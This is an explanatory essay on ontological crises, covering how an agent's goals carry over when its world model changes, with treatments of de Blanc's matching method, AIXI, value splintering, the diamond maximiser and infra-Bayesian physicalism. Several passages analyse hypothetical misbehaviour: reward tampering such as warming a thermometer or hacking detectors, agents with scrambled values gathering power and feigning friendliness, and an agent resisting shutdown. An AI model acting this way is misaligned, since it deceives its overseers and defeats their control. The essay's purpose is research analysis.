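# Ontological crises and concept extrapolation: carrying an agent's values into a new model of the world

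## What an ontological crisis is and how it can go wrong

An ontological crisis occurs when an agent adopts a new model of the world in which its goal, defined in terms of the old model, has no clear meaning. The idea belongs to artificial intelligence research, where Peter de Blanc (2011) first defined it in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, but people go through something similar. *Ontological Crisis*, a reference entry on LessWrong, an online forum that has hosted much of the discussion, gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and finds that aims based on that faith have become obsolete or even nonsensical.

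An agent, in de Blanc's usage, is any person or thing that acts to achieve a goal. To choose among actions, it has to predict where each would lead, which it does using a world model. The ontology is the set of entities and states that the model uses to describe the world. Philosophers also use the word for the study of what exists, but computer scientists mean only the way a particular system represents reality, as Pärnpuu (2016) explains in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*. A chess program's ontology consists of the pieces, the squares and the possible positions. Its goal can be expressed as a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each state of the model, with higher numbers for states the agent prefers, such as 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. The agent then picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of these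 numbers weighted by how probable the action makes each outcome.

A chess program will never have an ontological crisis, because the rules of chess specify everything that exists on the board, but an agent that acts in the physical world could have one. A programmer who writes such an agent's utility function by hand must understand its ontology, which is easiest if the programmer also designed that ontology. But an agent that can never revise its ontology is not very powerful. De Blanc therefore considers an agent that starts with an ontology its programmers understand and later upgrades or replaces it.

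His example is an agent taught classical physics, whose task is to maintain a particular temperature in a given region of space. The goal is easy to write down in the classical model, because temperature depends on the movement of atoms. The utility function can take the velocities of the atoms in the region, compute a temperature from them and return a high number if the result is close to the target. Now the agent learns quantum physics. Atoms are not clearly defined objects in the new model, let alone basic ones, and the new ontology may not include them at all. The utility function still takes the velocities of atoms as its input, but the new model doesn't supply them. The agent may predict the world better than before, including every thermometer reading, and still be unable to rank two future states by its own goal, which it must do in order to plan.

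Physicists kept the concept of temperature through this change and know how to apply it to quantum systems, so a sensible translation exists, but the agent has no procedure for finding it. De Blanc proposed mapping the states of the new model onto states of the old one and using the old states' utilities.

How hard the translation is depends on what has happened to the things the goal refers to. Sometimes an entity turns out to consist of other things. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in an online reference project that Eliezer Yudkowsky started, imagines an agent whose goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The amount of diamond seems easy to define as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. Suppose the programmers know atomic physics but not nuclear physics, so that carbon is a basic type of object in the agent's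 model, with no internal parts. When experiments reveal the nucleus, the commonsense response is to redefine carbon as any atom whose nucleus has six protons, and carry on as before. The entry describes this "utility rebinding" as an open problem without even a candidate formula. De Blanc's mapping is arguably a candidate, though it is practical only for small models.

The problem is worse when one kind of entity splits into several. Once the diamond-making agent learns about neutrons, it finds that some carbon nuclei have two more than ordinary ones. These carbon-14 atoms form the same chemical bonds as other carbon but are heavier. The old goal doesn't determine whether they count, because the old model didn't distinguish them, and more physics won't settle it. Arbital compares this with the question of how much people should care about chimpanzees, whose brains have an architecture similar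 to that of human brains but smaller frontal cortexes and no capacity for recursive language. The category "person" developed around whole human minds, and describing minds in terms of their parts forces a decision about creatures that have only some of those parts. Choosing how to translate the old goal into the new model is therefore partly a choice about what to value.

The entity a goal refers to may also not exist. Pärnpuu calls such goals "warrantless" and gives the example of a system whose owner tells it to locate his sister when he has no sister. The sister has no counterpart in the new model, so one can only ask what the goal was for. The loss of faith is a case of this kind, though milder than it first appears. Pärnpuu observes that a former Christian may go on helping the poor and justify it by the common good instead of the Bible. Pärnpuu concludes that the term "ontological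 crisis" covers problems of very different difficulty that need different methods, and the contrast between the proton and the missing sister supports this.

An agent's model of the world can change without new physics. A realistic agent would think about wings when doing aerodynamics and about atoms when doing chemistry, and would revise these representations whenever it found more efficient ones. Arbital expects a computational discovery that changes how best to represent diamond to come much earlier than any discovery about what diamond is made of.

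### Goals stated in terms of percepts

One way to avoid the problem is to define the agent's goal over its percepts, the inputs from its sensors, instead of over its world model. Percepts stay the same type whatever the agent comes to believe about their causes. For example, a camera delivers the same kind of image to a classical physicist and to a quantum physicist. A utility function over sequences of percepts therefore keeps its meaning when the agent's world model changes. De Blanc's example of such an agent is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent.

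At each step AIXI outputs an action and receives a percept that includes a numerical reward. It does not know what environment it is in, so it considers every computable one, represented as a program $q$ that turns actions into percepts. A program of length $|q|$ bits starts with the weight $2^{-|q|}$, so a program ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight. As percepts come in, AIXI discards the programs that are inconsistent with them. At step $k$ it takes the action that maximises the expected total future reward $r_k + \dots + r_m$, averaged by weight over the remaining programs. AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent achieves a higher expected reward under the same starting weights (*From AGI to ASI*, 2026), though others may do better in particular environments. No computer could run it, so *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012)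 presents it as more a theory or formal definition than an algorithm.

AIXI can move from classical to quantum physics without trouble. It shifts weight from programs that predict classical observations to programs that predict quantum ones, much as it does after any other observation, and its rewards are still numbers in the same channel.

De Blanc still rejects the solution, because people build agents to change the world and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes. The signal comes from an external system that the agent may seek to manipulate. If the reward in the temperature example depends on a thermometer, an agent can get the full reward by warming the thermometer and letting the room freeze. Likewise, if the goal of Arbital's diamond-maker were to receive pictures of diamonds, its best strategy would be to seize control of its own webcam. A programmer also can't simply instruct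 AIXI to care about the diamonds themselves, because its hypotheses are arbitrary programs, and only their output, the predicted percepts, has a known meaning. Such a program may contain a model of every atom in the environment, but there is no general rule for finding the diamonds in it.

Later work relies less on reward. The formal framework in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) assigns a utility between 0 and 1 to each history of actions and observations, with AIXI's reward as one way of defining it. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) rigorously extend AIXI to a wide class of utility functions. They are partly motivated by a concern close to de Blanc's, that an agent that maximises reward would arguably seek power whatever rewards its creators chose to give it, even at their expense. But their utility functions still take as input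 a record of the agent's actions and percepts. A programmer who wants diamonds must say which of these records come from worlds that contain diamonds, and this still requires an ontology, a model of what lies behind the percepts.

A sceptical comment on the Arbital entry offers another defence of percepts. The commenter argues that an agent that learned from its perceptions what a word such as "programmer" refers to could relearn it in the same way under a new physics, or, more probably, that its beliefs about the referent would adjust along with all its other beliefs. The commenter blames the difficulty on the diamond example, which is so simple that it tempts people to write a world model by hand and point to the diamonds in it, a strategy that would fail for other reasons anyway. The commenter does grant that there is some real problem in getting agents to care about things in the world.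 The objection is a good one against hand-written ontologies, but it is weaker for carbon-14, because a learned concept must also either include or exclude the isotope, and the examples the agent learned from may not settle which.

### When the translation fails

In a LessWrong post from October 2011, the Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong gave an informal typology of what might happen when an agent's goal depends on its world model and the attempt to carry the goal into a new model goes wrong. In his example, an agent that maximises pleasure over time discovers relativity and learns that the amount of time that passes for a person varies with how they move. Depending on how it reinterprets "time", the agent might accelerate happy people to nearly the speed of light, forbid them to move, or do something much stranger.

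Armstrong sees no danger if the agent can no longer make sense of the world, because it could then do nothing. He considers this case very unlikely, since the agent's own observations and deductions led it to the new model. He rates the danger as low if the agent understands the world but its utility function has become so scrambled that no action affects its utility. This might happen if utilities came to depend on the exact microscopic state of a chaotic system. The agent would have no reason to prefer one action to another and would most likely become inert. If the scrambled values are alien but the agent can affect how well they are satisfied, the danger is very high, because it has the usual reasons to gather power and to seem friendly in the meantime. However, people might notice such bizarre values. Armstrong rates the danger as maximal if the new values resemble the old ones with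 a lot of noise added. Human values are complex, so a distorted copy is probably no safer than an alien set, and it is harder to notice. With only a little noise the danger is still high, but safety precautions written into the utility function might keep some of their effect.

In this scheme, medium-sized errors are the most dangerous because they do enough damage to matter but can still go unnoticed. These danger ratings are based only on argument, and readers disputed several of them in the comments.

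The inert agent drew the most criticism. One reader replied that an agent that finds it very hard to influence what it values might still act for the sake of improbable worlds where influence is easier, gather resources to find out whether influence is possible, or behave in a seemingly random and quite destructive way for a minute gain in probability. Armstrong answered that he had meant an agent that cannot influence what it values at all. That leaves almost no cases, since, as someone else pointed out, an agent can always suspect that faulty hardware led to its conclusion and investigate. Another objection was that the agent might not become inert even if its overall goal stopped guiding it. Its subsystems, such as one that manages memory, might keep working coherently and end up steering the whole agent. A quiet shutdown would be a good outcome, but somebody would have to design it in.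 If these replies are right, the "low" rating understates the danger. The reassurance about bizarre values also looks doubtful, because an agent of roughly human intelligence would see the use of keeping its human observers happy.

Another reply is that a crisis may never happen. If designers write both the agent's prior (its starting probabilities) and its utility function in one ontology, the agent can never abandon that ontology. If the prior is rich enough, the agent will model new observations using the old ontology's concepts. Otherwise, it will grow more and more confused. The utility function still applies unchanged, but it may no longer correspond to reality as its designers intended.

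Arbital describes such an agent, a variant of AIXI that considers only universes made of classical atoms and counts the diamonds in them. When it sees evidence for quantum physics, it adopts the simplest explanation available to it, that an enormous computer built of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and controlling what appears on the agent's webcam. It then tries to maximise diamond in the supposed universe outside the computer. Its utility function still applies to every universe it considers, but the agent no longer cares about the diamonds its makers wanted. An agent can therefore lose its intended goal without any visible crisis, so watching for confusion may not detect the failure.

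### Splintering and extrapolation

The same critic of Armstrong's typology thought that how values generalise matters well before any change of ontology, and that an agent that generalises them well up to that point would very probably continue to do so. Armstrong's later work, some of it with Rebecca Gorman, takes a similarly broad view and uses the terms "model splintering" and "value splintering". Model splintering happens when features or concepts that hold in one world model break down in the transition to another. For instance, the ideal gas model describes any gas by its pressure, volume and temperature. The more accurate van der Waals equations apply differently to different gases, so "a litre of gas at standard temperature and pressure" splinters into a litre of nitrogen, a litre of oxygen and so on. Value splintering happens when model splintering makes a value, goal or reward invalid.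 For example, an agent might be rewarded for keeping down the concentration of some gas in the atmosphere, as measured by a network of detectors. The reward tracks the actual concentration while nobody interferes with the detectors, but stops tracking it once the agent is able to hack them.

The proposed solution is concept extrapolation, which means extending a feature or concept from one world model to another, or from a narrow set of cases to other cases. It is called value extrapolation when what is extended is a value, a goal or a reward. In the detector example, value extrapolation would mean finding a reward that still tracks the condition of the air when the detectors' readings no longer do.

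These terms cover much more than ontological crises. In episode 18 of AXRP, a podcast on AI alignment research, titled *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong places a visit to a slightly unfamiliar setting and a change in one's whole ontology on a single continuum. If he is right, researchers can study small splinterings now and expect to learn something about large ones. A critic of the formal version replied that these are two different problems. An image classifier that has seen only black cats and white dogs may sort animals by colour and will then fail on a white cat, but only its input has changed, not its model of the world. The critic would reserve "splintering" for what a learning system does to itself, because the two problems are prevented in different ways, but agrees that the remedies may be much the same once either problem has occurred.

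*The Specification Trap* (2025) distinguishes more firmly between distributional shift and a change in what the categories mean. Engineers can in principle detect distributional shift, a change in the statistics of a system's inputs, and correct it by retraining on new data. A change in what the categories mean is a conceptual problem. For example, when millions of people write with the help of language models, the difference between human and machine authorship raises a question about honesty that did not exist when developers first gave the models their values, and that more data of the old kind would not have answered.

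What researchers can gain from studying ontological crises depends partly on how well the small cases represent the large ones. In the forum thread *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader agreed that the problem was important but thought it involved so many hard philosophical problems that looking for specific algorithms seemed doomed, or at least highly premature. The contrary hope is that a small, precise version of a philosophical problem gives researchers something to check their methods against. But can they measure whether a method has carried a goal across correctly when, in cases like carbon-14, the old goal does not determine what "correctly" means? And if a method did succeed, would that teach them anything about other philosophical problems?

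## Translating a utility function by matching two world models

De Blanc's mapping pairs each new state with the old states that behave most like it. He works this out for a simple class of models and tries it on one example. He expects that in practice an agent would have a probability distribution over many ontologies. The programmers would write a utility function for one of them, and a program would translate it to all the others before anyone switched the agent on. In the paper he considers only two ontologies: the old one, $O_0$, for which the programmers wrote the utility function $U$, and the new one, $O_1$, which the agent now believes to be more accurate.

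### The matching criterion

Both ontologies are finite state models, with a finite number of hidden states that the agent does not observe directly. At each time step the agent outputs a motor symbol, such as "move left". The model then enters a state that depends on this symbol and the previous state, and outputs a sensor symbol that depends only on the state it has entered. For each motor symbol $x$, column $j$ of the transition matrix $T^x$ contains the probability of each possible next state when the current state is $j$. Column $j$ of the output matrix $A$ contains the probability of each sensor symbol in state $j$. These matrices specify the model completely, and subscripts show which ontology they belong to.

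The translation is a function $\phi$ from new states to old ones. It is stochastic, which means that it sends a new state to a probability distribution over old states and not necessarily to a single old state. If there are $n_0$ old states and $n_1$ new ones, $\phi$ is an $n_0 \times n_1$ matrix whose columns each sum to 1. The utility of a new state $j$ is then the average of the old utilities, weighted by column $j$:

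$$(U \circ \phi)(j) = \sum_i \phi_{ij}\, U(i)$$

De Blanc wants $\phi$ to meet three conditions. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on their states' labels. If the models are isomorphic, meaning identical except for the labels, $\phi$ should be the relabelling that turns one into the other. If they are nearly isomorphic, $\phi$ should nearly be such a relabelling. Only the last condition matters in practice, since an agent has no reason to replace a model with an identical one. De Blanc expects it to apply because both models describe the same reality, so they should resemble each other.

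To measure how close $\phi$ comes to a relabelling, he introduces a second stochastic map, $\phi^{-1}$, from old states to new ones. It need not be a true inverse. With both maps, each model can simulate the other, which computer scientists call bisimulation. For example, the agent can predict the effect of action $x$ in the new model by translating its current state into the old model with $\phi$, applying the old transition matrix $T_0^x$, and translating the result back with $\phi^{-1}$. If the match is good, $\phi^{-1} T_0^x \phi$ will be close to $T_1^x$, and $\phi T_1^x \phi^{-1}$ will be close to $T_0^x$. The two models should also give similar predictions of what the agent will sense, so $A_0\phi$ should be close to $A_1$, and $A_1\phi^{-1}$ to $A_0$.

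"Close" here refers to the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution $q$ approximates another distribution $p$:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. When $p$ is certain of one outcome, it is simply $-\ln q$ for that outcome. An approximation that gives the true outcome a probability of 0.99 costs 0.01, one that gives it ½ costs 0.69, and one that rules it out costs infinity. To compare two matrices, de Blanc adds up the divergences of their columns, treating each model's own matrices as the truth and the translated ones as the approximation. He then looks for the $\phi$ and $\phi^{-1}$ that minimise the total:

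$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x\phi^{-1}) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\phi^{-1})$$

The sensor terms in this formula follow de Blanc's verbal description. His printed formula instead has $\phi^{-1}A_0\phi$ and $\phi A_1\phi^{-1}$, but these matrices generally can't be multiplied together. In his example, $\phi^{-1}$ has four columns but $A_0$ has three rows. This looks like a slip in writing out the formula, because the verbal version makes sense and is consistent with his results.

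### A corridor with an extra cell

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so the old utilities are 0, 0, 0 and 1. Then it discovers the corridor has five cells. De Blanc thinks the natural answer is that it should still stand at the right end. With some stretching, one might argue for the cell next to the end, since the corridor is longer than the agent expected, but any other answer would be counterintuitive.

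De Blanc searched for the maps by hill-climbing, which means starting from random values and making small changes as long as they lower the total. The program found several local optima, solutions that no small change improves, so a single run can't be trusted. The best $\phi$ from ten runs sends each cell of the new corridor to the cells of the old one with these probabilities:

| New cell | Old left end | Old second cell | Old third cell | Old right end |
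|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left end | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The new end cells match the old end cells, and the second and fourth new cells match the second and third old cells. The new middle cell is split almost evenly between those two old cells. The new utilities are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, as intuition suggests.

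The match is far from perfect as a simulation. If the agent moves right from the new middle cell, it reaches the fourth cell with certainty. Translated into the old model, it starts in the second or third cell with about equal probability and moves to the third or fourth. Translating back with de Blanc's $\phi^{-1}$ gives a probability of about 0.50 that it is now at the right end, 0.36 that it is in the fourth cell, where it actually is, and 0.14 that it has not moved. De Blanc remarks that translating a state to the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is reasonable for the old inner cells, which return to themselves with a probability of about 0.85, but it overstates the recovery of the new middle cell, which does so with a probability of only 0.276. Some loss is inevitable because the old model has only four states to represent the new model's five.

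The goal survives this loss because the agent can see when it is at the right end, which has its own sensor symbol. The term $D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi)$ is therefore zero only if $\phi$ sends the new right end entirely to the old one and sends no other cell there. This condition alone fixes all five utilities. The transition terms mostly determine how $\phi$ divides the three inner cells of the new model between the two inner cells of the old one, which makes no difference to this goal. This division would matter if the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four old cells. The new utilities would then be 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0, which are less obviously right.

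### A replica that predicts the same things

A smaller example, which is the present author's own and not de Blanc's, shows what happens when the goal concerns something that the sensors don't reveal. The old model of a display case has two states, "diamond" and "empty", with utilities 1 and 0. The new model has three: "diamond", "replica" and "empty". The replica is perfect, in that it looks and behaves exactly like the diamond. The agent sees either a sparkle or nothing, and its only action leaves every state unchanged, so both transition matrices are identity matrices. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the probabilities with which $\phi$ sends the new diamond, replica and empty states to the old "diamond", then:

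$$A_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \phi = \begin{pmatrix} a & b & c \\ 1-a & 1-b & 1-c \end{pmatrix}$$

Since $A_0$ is the identity matrix, $A_0\phi$ is just $\phi$, and the sensor term for the new model is

$$D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) = -\ln a - \ln b - \ln(1-c)$$

This is zero only if $a = 1$, $b = 1$ and $c = 0$. Sending the replica to "diamond" with a probability of only ½ costs 0.69, and sending it entirely to "empty" costs infinity, because the old model never predicts a sparkle from an empty case. So the sensor term puts the replica on "diamond", and the new utilities are

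$$(1 \;\; 0)\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = (1 \;\; 1 \;\; 0)$$

The transition terms don't change this. There are only two old states for three new ones, so two of the new states have to share an old state. The best $\phi^{-1}$ sends the old "diamond" to the new diamond and the replica with probability ½ each, for a total of $2\ln 2 \approx 1.39$. No other pair of maps gives a lower total. The transition terms would be equally low if the diamond shared an old state with the empty case, so the sensor terms determine which two states merge.

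A different measure of closeness wouldn't help either. Swapping the labels "diamond" and "replica" in the new model leaves all its matrices unchanged, so any method that meets de Blanc's first condition, and therefore ignores labels, must give the two states the same utility if it gives a single answer at all. Matching the models by their predictions can't detect a difference that matters only to value, and nothing in either model shows whether the programmers wanted a real diamond or only the sparkle. If they cared only about the sparkle, a utility of 1 for the replica is correct. If they wanted a real diamond, an agent that could make either would still make whichever was easier.

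The missing information has to come from somewhere else. *Implications of automated ontology identification*, a discussion on the AI Alignment Forum about whether a machine could automatically extend a narrow set of human answers to new cases, raises a related puzzle. If this extension requires an understanding of human values, but the answers all concern objective questions, it is unclear where the information about values would come from. One reply in the discussion is that it comes from assuming that a true boundary exists. But that assumption does not determine which side of the boundary the replica falls on.

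### Limits and objections

De Blanc presents the method as a starting point. He calls it ad hoc and says that it applies only to a certain class of ontologies and is not computationally tractable for large ones. It also assumes that the agent's sensors and motors never change, since both models must use the same symbols. He leaves open what to do when someone replaces a sensor, when the two models use time steps of different lengths, or when the states are continuous. He would also like to drop the distinction between not knowing which model is right and not knowing which state the world is in. The agent would then have a single model with utilities for only some of its states, and would have to generalise to the rest. Finally, he suggests finding out how people reinterpret their own values in new ontologies, which is the subject of the next section.

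A reader in the LessWrong thread *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc* complained that de Blanc doesn't explain why he uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The divergence isn't symmetric ($D(p\,\|\,q)$ usually differs from $D(q\,\|\,p)$), and the reader wondered whether this would make an agent behave erratically as it changed ontologies. The worry seems misplaced for a single change, because swapping the old and new models, along with $\phi$ and $\phi^{-1}$, only reorders the four parts of the total. It is more serious for a series of changes, since the criterion doesn't guarantee that translating through an intermediate model gives the same utilities as translating directly.

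Another objection is that the agent shouldn't have to construct $\phi$ at all, because the evidence that leads to a new ontology usually suggests how it relates to the old one. Special relativity, for instance, changed the range of possible velocities but also showed how to combine them. This is a good objection for theories that scientists derive from older ones, but a weaker one if an agent learns its new model from raw data and nobody, including the agent, has worked out how its parts correspond to those of the old model.

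Another objection is that even if $\phi$ is right, $U \circ \phi$ is not what the agent wants. Suppose the agent believes that a line has positions 0 to 9 and wants to be as far along it as possible, so the utility of a position is its number. It then learns that there are really 100 positions, ten for each old one. If $\phi$ maps positions 90 to 99 to the old position 9, they all have the same utility, and the agent has no reason to go on from 90 to 99. The new utility function rises only at every tenth position, whereas one would expect it to rise at every position.

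However, this example uses a $\phi$ that sends each new state to a single old one, whereas de Blanc's map can send a new state to a mixture of old ones. In the corridor, old utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 become 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3, which rise unevenly but at every step. This smoothness is a by-product of matching predictions, and the criterion does not ensure it. A more general remedy is to choose among all the utility functions on the new states that agree on average with the old one, using a further standard such as smoothness, symmetry or simplicity. The designers would have to supply that standard, which amounts to a preference about preferences. It would not help with the replica, because treating the replica like the diamond is the smoother, more symmetric and simpler choice.

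### Ontology identification and the diamond maximiser

Later work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, where de Blanc worked, calls the problem "ontology identification". This work drops de Blanc's assumption that someone can read both models. Arbital distinguishes two things that programmers may not know: what diamonds are ultimately made of, and how the agent's model represents them. The representation is clear in de Blanc's matrices but not in AIXI's programs. In Arbital's most extreme example, such a program simulates a whole universe, finds a superintelligent civilisation in it and gets that civilisation to predict the agent's sensor readings. To count the diamonds, a utility function would have to decode the thoughts of these beings, which would work only if they had worked out the answer.

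The institute's standard test case is the diamond-making agent from the previous section. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer*, written by Yudkowsky in 2015, describes the problem of writing a program that would create about as much diamond as is physically possible if it ran on an enormous computer. The entry defines a carbon atom as any nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons, so the programmers have already decided that carbon-14 counts. The utility of a history of the universe is the total time, in the sense used in relativity, that carbon atoms spend bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms.

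Such a simple goal is meant to separate the difficulty of pursuing any goal in the outside world from the complexity of human values. An "unreflective" version removes more difficulties, because the agent runs on an idealised computer separate from the world it acts on and never has to deal with other agents that predict its choices. According to the entry, ontology identification is then plausibly the main problem left. This makes the diamond maximiser a candidate testbed, but a commenter on the entry doubted that it was much easier than the problem people care about.

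Arbital proposes restricting the agent's hypotheses to a language that people can inspect, such as dynamic Bayesian networks, which describe how variables influence one another over time. Programmers could search such a network for whatever causes pictures of diamonds, which they can't do in an arbitrary program. Or they could search for the structure of diamond, meaning things made of six smaller parts of each of three types, each bound to four similar things in a tetrahedron. If the agent revised its model, it could run the same search again, so the programmers wouldn't need to know in advance where diamonds would appear in the model. Both searches fail if the simplest network that predicts the data just simulates some other program. A search for the causes of pictures would also find the replica as readily as the diamond, whereas a search for diamond's structure would reject the replica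 if it weren't made of carbon.

When a search turns up several candidates, Arbital recommends asking the programmers rather than optimising for a probability-weighted mixture of the candidates, which is what De Blanc's averaging produces. But to ask the programmers, the agent has to find them in its new model. If its instructions describe them as made of carbon atoms and the new model contains only quantum fields, it will be unable to identify either the programmers or the diamonds.

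Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, considers the same difficulty in a system that learns its goal from examples. The programmers label possible outcomes by how much diamond they contain, and write a tool that finds the atoms in the system's initial world model. When the system moves to nuclear physics, the tool may find no carbon. All outcomes are then equally good under the theory the system believes, and its actions depend on the tiny remaining probability that fundamental carbon atoms are hidden somewhere. Soares suggests keeping the labelled examples and reinterpreting them whenever the world model improves, using the same methods by which the system infers what lies behind its sense data. This would improve on translating a finished utility function, because the examples may contain information that the old model could not express. The examples still won't distinguish a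 replica from a diamond unless they include a replica, so the system would also need to notice which distinctions its data do not cover and ask about them. Soares calls this another open problem, and warns that a system might spend weeks asking about irrelevant details, such as wind and elevation, before asking about anything important.

He says the approach needs new ideas before it is close to being formalisable. He suspects it needs an understanding of world models with several levels, such as wings and atoms, because the higher levels seem relevant for describing goals. Arbital reports that nobody has proposed a way to do probability theory with such models, even given unlimited computing power, and suggests starting with two levels. Natural latents, which a later section describes, are a more recent attempt to say what the higher levels contain.

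### Valuing computations instead of physical states

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, and Alexander Appel have a theory in which the agent never translates its utility function from one physics to another. The theory builds on infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy says in episode 14 of AXRP (2022) is meant for analysing learning when one can't assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. An infra-Bayesian agent has a set of probability distributions instead of the usual single one, and it chooses the action with the best worst-case expected result across the set.

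Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, consider an agent that is part of the universe. Each of its hypotheses has its own set of physical states, $\Phi$, so one hypothesis may describe particles and another quantum fields. A utility function over $\Phi$ would lose its meaning whenever the agent changed hypothesis. They reject the obvious remedy, which is to give each hypothesis a map from its physical states to a fixed ontology in which the agent's values make sense. This map resembles de Blanc's $\phi$. With such maps, an agent that favours simple hypotheses would take strange ones too seriously, such as the hypothesis that a constant of nature doubles if every paperclip is red. That law would be extremely complicated to state in terms of particles, but it takes only a few more words once the hypothesis contains a map that picks out paperclips. The objection has less force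 against de Blanc, whose agent computes its map from two finished models and does not include it in either.

Their alternative is to place value on computations. Let $\Gamma$ be the set of all possible assignments of an output to each program in a collection. A hypothesis is then a joint belief about $\Gamma$ and $\Phi$. A function called the bridge transform uses this belief to determine which facts about computations the physical universe manifests, or roughly which programs it runs. The agent's preferences concern only what programs output and which programs the universe runs. Both have the same form under every hypothesis, so no crisis arises when $\Phi$ changes.

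The transform treats the universe as running a program if the physical state depends on the program's output. In the simplest case, there is one program, which outputs 0 or 1, and the agent has no idea which. Suppose a lamp is on with probability 0.9 if the output is 0, and 0.2 if it is 1. The two distributions share a probability of 0.2 that the lamp is on and 0.1 that it is off, so they overlap by 0.3. The probability that the universe does not run the program is therefore at most 0.3. The transform needs the agent to be completely uncertain about the output, which is why Kosoy and Appel use infra-Bayesianism. With ordinary probabilities, it would imply that almost every program is always running.

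To build a diamond maximiser this way, a designer chooses a theory of physics in which "diamond" has a clear meaning, such as classical chemistry or simple quantum mechanics, and writes a program that simulates it. The agent counts a history of that theory as real if the universe runs the corresponding computation, and prefers real histories with more diamond. The universe need not follow the chosen theory at its most basic level. The choice of theory matters because two definitions that agree in the actual universe may disagree in others, and Kosoy and Appel regard the choice as a matter of definition with no single right answer. The approach can in principle distinguish the diamond from the replica even when the agent's sensors can't, provided that the replica's inner workings differ and the designer has put that difference into the theory. For human values, Kosoy and Appel imagine a loss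 function based on a "theory of people" implicit in the brain, which nobody has written down.

The original theory implies the monotonicity principle: other things being equal, an agent can never prefer that the universe run fewer computations. The destruction of everything is then always the worst outcome, and adding a separate world can never make things worse, whatever happens in it. This is odd, because people can easily imagine worlds that are worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel consider several responses, including accepting the principle, and argue that an AI that followed it might still serve people well, since it would rarely have to choose between destruction and something worse. For an agent that values only its own experiences, the principle makes death the worst outcome, which they note is a reason to expect such an agent to resist being shut down.

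*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Ogren, 2025) removes the restriction. The original transform always leaves open the possibility that the universe runs every computation. Ogren's "conservative" version starts from the possibilities in which physics reveals as little as possible about the programs, so it does not assume unnecessary computations. Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar but simpler fix and expected it to interfere with learning, because a more detailed picture of the world would no longer always sharpen the agent's beliefs about which computations are running.

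As of 2021, Kosoy and Appel also had not proved that such an agent would learn well, and did not know how to define diamond in a theory whose laws involve chance. The theory's largest assumption is philosophical. When a reader asked how it solves ontology identification, Kosoy answered that it asserts that computations, and facts about which of them are manifest, are the correct ontology. The agent can revise its physics without limit, but it can't revise this layer. If value turned out to depend on something other than computation, the agent would have no hypothesis in which that was true, and would be in much the same position as Arbital's agent that believes only in classical atoms.

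## How people carry their values through a change of world view

De Blanc asks which cognitive algorithms people use when their ontology changes, because knowing this could help in building an agent that maximises human values. The answers so far are mostly arguments and historical cases, plus one psychological theory that its author calls preliminary.

Some alignment researchers think people are the best place to start. Some people care about diamonds, so a mechanism in the brain must be responsible, whereas there may be no way to make AIXI care about them. A sceptic replied that nobody values diamonds for their chemical make-up. Another reader suspected that human values only look stable because people use the word "values" for whichever parts of themselves happen to stay the same. Different parts might stay the same in a mind that could rewrite itself or become far more intelligent.

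### The coin-collecting robot

In 2012, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often writes on LessWrong, compared people to a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. The robot's world model contains everyday objects that obey roughly high-school physics, plus a rudimentary psychology for the people and pets. Its utility function is defined over these objects, so when a prankster replaces the world model with one based on modern particle physics, the function returns an error and the robot crashes.

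Dai argues that people's everyday models resemble the robot's old one. Their three basic kinds of thing are oneself, other people and dumb matter. In these models, the amount of pain someone feels is like a label attached to that person, and human values depend on that label. Particle physics has positions and velocities but no such labels. Even selfishness depends on the everyday model. A person can be selfish just by treating the item marked "self" differently from everything else, but an AI that models the world as particles would need a detailed description of itself before it could be selfish.

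To confront the crisis fully, people would have to replace their everyday model with one based on physics and translate their values into it, which nobody knows how to do. Dai thinks that they instead keep their old model and values, and add rules for consulting physics in limited circumstances. For example, someone who learns that X-rays damage cells can avoid them for fear of illness without working out which arrangements of particles count as an illness. Dai finds this habit rather clever. It lets people use new physics without deciding which patterns of particles constitute pain or the people themselves.

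He doubts that the habit can last, because it works only while selves and other people are easy to recognise. In the future, many people may have minds with unusual designs, exist as huge numbers of copies on strange hardware, or merge into groups with no clear boundaries between individuals. Physics could still predict what the hardware will do, but the everyday model would not show how many people there are or which of them is oneself. One reader raised the case of someone who wants to give everyone's views equal weight in a world of uploads, which are minds that run on computers. If a voter makes a thousand copies of herself, the principle of equal weight doesn't determine whether she has one vote or a thousand.

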